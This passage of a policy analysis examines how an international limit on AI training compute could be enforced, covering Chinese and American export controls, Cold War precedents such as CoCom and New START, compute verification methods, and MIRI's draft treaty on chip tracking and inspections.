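| Large models | Models trained on "core" national data | Models trained on "important" data, or with at least 10^26 FLOP, at least 2 trillion parameters, or abilities in the world's top ten |
| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork, tool use or rapid decision-making |
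| Chip design | None reported | Designs for advanced AI processors, flash storage and memory |
| Computing clusters | None reported | Technology for linking and managing 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Information processing | None reported | Several technologies, including voiceprint recognition |

("Core" data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and "important" data the class below it.)

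BIS used the same 10^26 figure in its abandoned diffusion rule. Two rival governments have therefore independently written the same number into their export rules, which would help if they ever negotiated a cap. Both used it to define which models cannot be exported freely, and neither used it to limit what its own developers may train.

The other tests for models are less useful for controlling compute. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or word fragment) they process. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, which is less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The top-ten test depends on what other developers release, so a model that needs a licence in March might not need one in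 June.

The draft's thresholds for agents include 60 agents working at once, or the use of 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy in choosing between them. A developer could probably adjust a test so that its system scores just below a threshold, much as Nvidia once slowed its chips' data exchange to comply with American rules. Another test covers fast decision-making systems that beat 90% of humans at standard games. Rong thinks it could cover the game-playing engines of Tencent and NetEase, though not the games themselves.

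The cluster threshold is the draft's closest equivalent to a control on compute. Ten thousand of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at about 0.8 × 10^15 operations per second each and 40% utilisation, would take about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. The same number of Nvidia B200s would take a little over four months. According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a Gulf or South-East Asian customer the complete hardware and software plan for such a cluster, or the source code that runs it. The company could still sell finished chips.

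### Exemptions and the interim rule

The draft has large exemptions for technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The draft exempts the open versions of the first two but covers ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed. It also exempts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten, because DeepSeek has published its weights.

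MOFCOM proposes to keep treating a new open-source release as an export but to license it automatically, with approval more or less on filing. A developer would therefore face less scrutiny for releasing its most dangerous model to the whole world than for installing it in a single foreign customer's data centre. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists the same automatic licensing for computing centres that Chinese firms build and run abroad for their own use, and for joint research using foreign resources. The ministry also promises easier licensing for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting.

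Online access is exempt too. Xie and Huang quote a MOFCOM spokesperson as saying that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers counts as a transfer, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface doesn't, nor does putting a lightweight version on their devices. By contrast, BIS began a month later to regulate chips by who uses them remotely.

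While the ministries revise the draft, exporters of any listed technology must register with MOFCOM first. This rule took effect the day of the announcement and covers deals already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must state the recipient, destination country, purpose and approximate price. According to CCTV News' *MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026), the rule is meant to help the ministry learn about demand for exports and guard against risks. MOFCOM can use the registrations to decide which deals to look into before they close, though registration is not a licence.

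Rong traces the draft to Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Beijing could reach a company that had already moved its headquarters abroad, but it used the NDRC's power to review foreign investment.

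### What the rare-earth controls showed

The best evidence of how MOFCOM enforces export controls comes from minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, MOFCOM and China's customs agency began requiring licences to export seven of them, and magnets that contain them, to any country.

Exports fell at once, and in May Chinese customs recorded about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth magnet exports, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it lacked magnets. CLEPA, the association of European car suppliers, said in early June that the ministry had approved only about a quarter of the several hundred applications from CLEPA's members. By August, after talks with Washington and Brussels, exports had risen above 6,000 tonnes, more than in August 2024.

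MOFCOM and customs can evidently close a legal trade within weeks and reopen it as policy requires. But magnets pass through ports and foreign buyers had few other suppliers, advantages the agencies would lack with AI. The slow licensing may also have come as much from a shortage of reviewers as from intent, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced a rule that reached much further. A foreign company would have needed its permission to ship a foreign-made product between two countries outside China if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value, or $100 of material in a $100,000 machine. The ministry planned to review case by case any sale for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. It has no inspectors in German or Taiwanese factories, so it would have relied on each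 seller to warn the next buyer in the chain. Beijing suspended the rule in November under a trade truce, before the 0.1% test was due to take effect.

MOFCOM would probably struggle to stop goods from reaching banned buyers through third countries, as an earlier ban suggests. In December 2024 it forbade sales of antimony, a metal used in batteries and flame retardants, to the United States and told buyers elsewhere not to send Chinese supplies on there. Reuters found in US customs records that between that December and April 2025 Thailand and Mexico sent more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides to the United States, about as much as in the previous three years combined. Some of it may not have been Chinese, but the pattern looks much like the traffic in Nvidia chips through South-East Asia. MOFCOM now asks the public to report illegal exports of strategic minerals, and its Announcement No.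 26 (2026) set out how it will handle those reports.

### What MOFCOM could do for a compute cap

Under an agreed cap, MOFCOM could stop Chinese companies from moving forbidden training runs abroad. It could license exports of Chinese AI chips and large clusters, and record where they went. It could also refuse rare earths to chipmakers in countries that broke the agreement. This would hurt the chipmakers once their stocks ran out, until they found other suppliers.

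None of this would limit a Chinese developer that trains domestically on chips already in the country. Smuggling Nvidia chips into China breaks American law, but MOFCOM has no duty to look for them. Other Chinese bodies would have to enforce the cap, and each holds only some of the relevant powers.

The NDRC has a say over large investments and their use of energy, although provincial and city planning offices handle many individual projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses commercial data-centre operators and collects figures on the country's computing power. It also shares responsibility for AI ethics. MIIT and nine other agencies issued ethics measures in April 2026 that build on a system where institutions mainly review themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

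The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether companies may offer AI services to the public, and had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It does not specialise in compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that China's three main AI regulations at the time focused on controlling information. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally, for example to speed up its own research, may never need the CAC's approval.

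No Chinese agency appears to license training runs by size, and China is not close to passing a general AI law that could give an agency that job. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the national legislature put AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft has appeared.

Little is public about how well these bodies could check a cap. MIIT put China's AI computing power in mid-2025 at 788 × 10^18 operations per second. If all those machines had worked on one model at 40% utilisation, they would have reached 10^26 FLOP in under four days. A national total therefore cannot show whether one company has broken the limit. An inspector would need each data centre's records of who ran what and for how long.

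### Would Beijing enforce a cap on its own developers?

Sceptics of an AI treaty with China argue that local officials would protect violators. Cities and provinces compete for AI companies and data centres, which bring investment, tax revenue and prestige, and a mayor who reports a leading local company loses all three. A ministry bureau would also find it hard to overrule the three state telecom operators, which run many of the country's data centres and whose chairmen rank close to a vice-minister. The central government also wants the industry to grow. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and serve partly to signal state support for AI companies.

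Bitcoin mining is a useful test case because, like AI computing, it fills warehouses with specialised chips and uses a great deal of electricity. In August 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Xiao had supported a mining company with subsidies and electricity, and had officials falsify statistics, which for several years hid how much power the company used.

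One counterargument is that Beijing gets results quickly once its leaders decide to act. They ordered a crackdown on Bitcoin mining in May 2021, when China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin computing power, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By July the recorded share was zero. In September it was back at 22%, and the Cambridge researchers suspected that miners had stayed in China and hidden their locations. Even a determined campaign backed by prison sentences left perhaps half of the mining running underground, though a frontier AI training run would be harder to hide than a few hundred mining machines.

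Beijing has already overruled AI developers on which chips they use. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. That removal order is more intrusive than anything BIS can do to an American company at home.

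But those orders served China's aim of self-sufficiency, and Bitcoin miners had no support among the top leaders. Under a compute cap, Beijing would have to hold back an industry it regards as vital for as long as the agreement lasted. If the leadership changed its mind, it could drop the cap without announcing it, because the Communist Party controls the inspectors, the official statistics and the courts.

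## Could national agencies coordinate well enough without a new body?

BIS and MOFCOM each control what leaves their own country, but governments can extend those controls by working together, without an international agency. Allies could apply the same export controls to the same customers, as Western countries did to the Soviet bloc for 44 years. The United States and China could also agree to limit AI training, with each enforcing the limit at home and checking on the other, much as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles.

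### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in January 1950. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how it worked. Members agreed on secret lists of goods that they would not freely sell to the Soviet Union, its allies or China. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom had no binding treaty and no power to punish anyone, but any member could veto another's request for an exception to sell one of the most sensitive items to a communist country. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most.

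CoCom kept each government informed of what the others were refusing to sell, so France, for example, could give up a sale with less fear that a neighbour would quietly take it. Members still argued about how much to ban, because the United States often wanted a near-total embargo while the Europeans, who traded more with the East, preferred a short list of military goods. The United States also pressed its view through a 1951 law that denied American aid to countries that did not join the embargo.

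Some CoCom members had an early form of compute control. From 1984 the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada, restricted supercomputer exports more tightly than CoCom required. They used a separate agreement because a few suppliers could agree faster than the whole committee.

The worst known breach of CoCom's rules shows how enforcement can fail when each country polices its own exporters. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union about $17 million of milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Its managers described the machines in the export papers as simpler models. A man who had worked on the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but CoCom could only pass the complaint to Tokyo, where the trade ministry accepted the company's denial. Japanese police acted in 1987, after the United States produced its own evidence. A Tokyo court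 fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and two years later its former members, Russia and others founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members. A senior State Department official told Congress in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM." Its members still agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, but each decides alone what to license. A member can sell an item that another has just refused the same buyer, as long as it consults or notifies the others. The arrangement has no list of target countries, and China does not belong to it.

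The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to AI chip controls. Any member can block a change to its control lists, including Russia, which has been under Western export controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Even if Russia agreed, the new entry would not oblige any member to refuse a sale to China.

### Why chip controls rest on separate deals

The United States sought cooperation from the few countries whose export controls mattered most. Its October 2022 restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China bound American suppliers but left their Dutch and Japanese competitors largely free to keep selling. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding, which they did not publish. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands tightened its own controls in September, eleven months after the American rule.

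Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates sales of machines that print circuits onto chips, made 8% of its machine sales in China in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders for machines that make less advanced chips, so the figures don't measure evasion. But a buyer that expects a control has months to stockpile while several governments write their rules.

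The allies also have narrower powers than BIS. Dutch and Japanese law mainly controls listed goods when they leave the country. Neither government has an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, which reaches foreign-made chips. BIS has used this difference as leverage, leaving allies in control of their own exporters as long as they use that control roughly as Washington wants. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted goods from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. It had made a similar offer over Russia in 2022, and according to Casey, 37 countries committed to controls much like the American ones.

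This system is untidy, but it has had one large success. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Each machine is the size of a bus and needs ASML's engineers to keep it running, so a smuggler could do little with one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype machine, which had not yet produced working chips. By then, the Dutch controls had given the allies at least six years more time.

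A coalition of this kind can therefore do much of what an international body would if the aim is to keep equipment from a rival. It needs far fewer members than CoCom's 17, because few countries make the essential machines and components. Its members have less influence over finished chips, which pass through countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that trade with both sides and do not want to join a bloc against China. Such a coalition also does not limit the AI models its own members train.

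### The incentive to cheat on a shared limit

A limit on training would have to bind both the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

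Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree not to let anyone train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each can keep to the limit or secretly let a developer exceed it. The values below are illustrative. The American result comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | China keeps the limit | China exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US exceeds it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

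Cheating gets the United States 4 points instead of 3 if China complies, and 1 instead of 0 if China cheats. China faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 point each, although both would have been better off if they had both complied and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections can change the result. Let d be the probability that inspectors discover a violation early enough for the other country to resume its own training, which reduces the cheating country's payoff from 4 to 1. The expected payoff from cheating on a partner who complies is then 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance whenever d is above one third. With these payoffs, inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss more than half of them, but they have to be quick, because finding an illegal training run after the model is finished may be too late.

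The governments may also care about more than winning. If American leaders feared losing control of their own AI, they might value a secret lead at 2 instead of 4. They would then prefer to keep the limit if they were confident enough that China would too. Let p be the probability that China complies. Keeping the limit is worth 3p to the United States, and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so keeping it is better if p is above one half. But if falling behind would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, p has to be above 11/12, or about 92%. Each side will therefore demand better evidence of compliance the more decisive it thinks a lead in AI would be.

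These calculations don't depend on having an international agency. American officials would probably trust American inspectors in Chinese data centres more than they would trust an agency's staff, and Chinese officials would likewise trust their own inspectors more.

### How New START managed without an agency

The United States and Russia used this method for their largest nuclear weapons. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in February 2011, each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged figures on their forces, including each missile's location and unique identifying number. Between exchanges they notified each other when weapons moved, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

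Each country could also make 18 inspections a year. The visiting team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its arrival and named the base only after landing. At a missile base, it chose one missile, and the hosts opened the nose to show the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. The two governments took disputes to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where their diplomats could decide only by agreement. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

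A compute treaty could copy much of this. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres and chip serial numbers, report large transfers, and allow a fixed number of short-notice visits. An agreement between them would also cover most of the world's large AI supercomputers. In the sample used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in early 2025 and China about 15%.

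Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Tracking AI chips from the factory in this way would be harder because most of the advanced ones are made in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan's government would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors, and a treaty that left out its factories would miss the best place to count chips. This is a practical reason to involve a third party, even if the agreement itself has only two members.

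Data centres differ from missile bases in other ways. Most in the United States belong to private companies, so Congress would have to give foreign officials a right of entry. Unlike a missile, a cluster can also be quietly repurposed overnight, from serving customers to training a forbidden model.

New START also depended on the two governments' willingness to continue. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during the war in Ukraine. Six months later, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the numerical limits. The commission could not overrule Russia. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

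### How ready is compute verification?

Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they could do much more with simple methods: working beside a company's staff, questioning them, examining the hardware and reading digital records. The article compares hiding a training run under these conditions to taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing. The comparison is plausible for a known data centre whose owner cooperates, but much less so if the host government is helping to hide the run.

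Checking what the chips are computing is harder. A person standing next to a server can learn almost nothing about what it is running without special tools, and a company won't hand its code and model weights to a rival state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) examines this problem under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be. One answer is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area and issues a cryptographic statement of what it ran. Nvidia's H100 and newer chips already have this feature, which can support limited checks on less sensitive work. But the statement is only as trustworthy as the chip, so Chinese officials would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a secret way to fake it, and American officials would have to believe the same of Huawei.

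Inspectors can also check a developer's computations by repeating some of them. The developer records its computations in many small segments, and the inspectors choose some at random and rerun them on a machine that both sides trust. If 1% of the segments are false, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. This works only on recorded computations, so inspectors also need a way to detect unrecorded ones. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute*, a design discussed on the forum LessWrong, would have the inspector sample the network links between machines so that the operator can't predict which link or when. One participant in that discussion recommended starting with checks on inference and audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

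The field of AI treaty verification is still small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended another in May 2026, on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to its weights or machines. It covered cryptographic proofs, repeated computation and physical sensors.

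In late 2026, the two countries could probably verify an agreement on the number and location of declared chips, but they could not yet reliably verify a 10^26 limit on training if one of them was determined to cheat. For now they would have to combine chip counts with intrusive visits, intelligence and whistleblowers, and accept more uncertainty than New START's inspectors did.

### The gap in domestic law

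Even with perfect verification, each government would still need a law to enforce the limit on its own developers. Export law can't do this, because an American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns exports nothing. BIS can regulate some transfers of technology to foreigners, including foreign employees inside the United States, but this gives it no general power to limit the size of a training run. China's export law doesn't give its government that power either.

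BIS came closest to closing part of the gap in September 2024, when it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations in the next six months. The rule would also have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. About 44,000 B200 chips have that capacity, and at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^26 operations in a month. The proposal followed President Biden's order that the Commerce Department collect information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence.

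Companies would have had to report on their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their safety tests. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds. The government would have learned who was training models and on what scale, but the rule would not have stopped any company from training. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

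Members of Congress have since proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, compares three proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

The proposals differ in how much they would help enforce a limit on training. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but a company can train a model and use it internally without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a compute cap. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its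 measures would start 18 months after passage, which is a long time at the pace of AI progress in 2026. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would apply from December 2028.

A new American regulator would enforce only the American side of a shared limit. China would need to give one of its own agencies a similar job, and both agencies would need authority to act on what the other country's inspectors found.

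### Enforcement as a bargaining chip

National agencies answer to leaders who also want trade deals and may override an agency's findings to get them. Bown (2020), in *Export Controls*, describes the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had violated the settlement and cut it off from American suppliers. The following month President Trump, who was negotiating with President Xi over trade, told the department to find a way to restore ZTE's access.

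The trade truce of November 2025 went further, because both governments suspended controls for a year. The United States suspended its six-week-old rule on affiliates of companies on its export restriction lists. China suspended the rare-earth controls it had announced in October and a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Both governments had defended these measures as matters of national security, but they suspended them in a deal that also covered tariffs and port fees.

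The bargaining continued in 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* lists the easing of American controls on chips such as the H200 among the steps that reduced tensions between the two countries. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the presidents extended the truce by two months in September.

The US government has not treated every control as negotiable, though. It issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy with a licence.

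A government's willingness to bargain over export controls could help it agree to a shared limit, since each country would have to give something up. But the same willingness could weaken the limit once one side breaks it. An American president might overlook a Chinese violation in return for steady supplies of rare earths, as Trump set aside the order against ZTE. Companies that had obeyed the limit would then have little reason to keep doing so. An international body could publish a finding that neither president could withdraw, but the American president could still ignore it.

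### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments talked about AI at three summits in 2026, and they have described the results rather differently. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirming the agreement after Bessent announced it.

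Experts then disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objected that this would treat talks on reducing risk as an arms-control negotiation.

The presidents took the less ambitious course when they met in Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced both, according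 to Wu, so the agreement on the channel is well established. However, Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow development.

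After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not describe an agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The clearest precedent is from 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

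None of these statements mentions a limit on compute, an exchange of data on chips or a right to inspect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives one reason to expect slow progress. Beijing would see limits on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts, partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine months after that crisis, but did not sign a treaty allowing inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

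## What would a new international agency look like?

When American and Chinese inspectors disagree about what they have found, no higher authority can settle the dispute. An international compute agency would have its own staff and a procedure for reaching decisions. The proposals differ on how much the agency could do, and especially on whether the United States and China could block it.

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues published MIRI's draft agreement in November 2025. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It appears on the website of the 2025 book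 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two texts share long passages, and a comment in the MIRI agreement still mentions the ISIA, though the agreement's articles don't create it. The treaty's drafters call their text an illustration and admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### Who would decide

Under Article III of the treaty text, every member state would have one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year and sets policy and the budget. The conference would elect 10 of the 15 members of an executive council to two-year terms, with regions fairly represented. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain. The council would appoint a director-general to run a technical secretariat, with divisions for tracking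 chips, checking how owners use them and controlling research.

The five permanent members would keep their seats but have no veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and appointing or dismissing the director-general would need two thirds. Eight countries could therefore order an inspection even if the United States and China both voted against it. The five permanent members might still be able to stall decisions if they and one ally stayed away, because the council could not meet without two thirds of its members.

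The MIRI agreement has no conference. Its executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which corresponds to the ISIA's secretariat. Other countries could join the agreement, attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit other powerful states eventually, but they kept it small at first because a body with few members can change the rules quickly, and because no agreement would work without the United States and China.

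Both texts give the director-general one emergency power, to immediately change the limits on training, the size of unmonitored chip clusters or research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the ISIA, a majority could keep the new limit in force, while under the MIRI agreement either the United States or China could let it expire.

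### The limits on training and research

The MIRI agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or doing more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

These limits are far stricter than the 10^26 threshold in the abandoned American diffusion rule. It would take 14,000 B200 chips three months to perform 10^26 operations, but less than a day to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a new model with that much compute would be illegal. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

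Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because training methods keep improving. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will, in a little over four years, match what a run of 10^26 achieves today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, training across distant sites and better AI chips. Each country would need a domestic agency to enforce the research rules. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, although *Article IX* of the treaty text assigns this job to the ISIA's own staff.

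Research would be much harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments could follow what many of them do. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention. In August 2025, they also assumed that running existing models (inference) would not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption was doubtful by June 2026, when Anthropic cited signs that its models were helping to build their successors. An agency starting now would have to monitor inference much more closely, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might be impossible.

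### Bringing the chips under watch

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility declared to the CTB. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, but a small company might have to move its servers into a bigger building and use them remotely.

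Governments would give the CTB a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips, even within one country, would need to give 14 days' notice and get the CTB's approval. An American company would need an international body's permission to send a rack of servers from Texas to Ohio, whereas BIS has no say in such a move today. Broken chips would count as working until the CTB certified their destruction.

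The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so their owner could do little harm unobserved. But someone who linked 100 such clusters could reach 10^24 in about a week, with roughly $50 million of hardware, if the links were fast enough. The agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but enforcement would depend on detecting it. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

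Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's factories are a problem because Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty alongside Beijing. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA nuclear inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States, although it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

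One clause could be a serious obstacle for American allies because it would require the whole executive council to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members. The United States could still keep ASML's best machines out of China, but China could also stop ASML from selling one to South Korea or the United States.

### Approvals and inspections

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit its code, data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and could insist on changes. They would also check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. The CTB could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it showed worrying abilities. *Article IV* of the treaty text gives the ISIA similar powers, and lets a country appeal if the agency takes too long.

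The ISIA would keep what it learned about a declared run confidential unless it found a violation, while the CTB would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments for use in their own verification. A French or Indian developer might well object to showing its methods to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

The CTB could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeated computations to check how owners used their chips at declared sites. If it could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors.

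If a government suspected that another country had an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that the host must normally accept. The host would have 24 hours to let the team in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, slightly more than New START allowed. Both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors, and the drafters hope to speed up approval with lists agreed in advance.

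Under *Article X* of the treaty text, a majority of the ISIA's council could order a challenge inspection. The MIRI agreement would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could refuse an inspection of its own sites. Both drafts borrow the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it.

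The double veto would make the MIRI agreement strong at keeping declared sites within the rules but weak at exposing a secret project run by one of its two leading members. A training run between the two thresholds can't start until both countries approve it, and neither country can raise the 10^24 ceiling alone. But either country can also block an inspection of a suspicious warehouse.

### What happens after a violation

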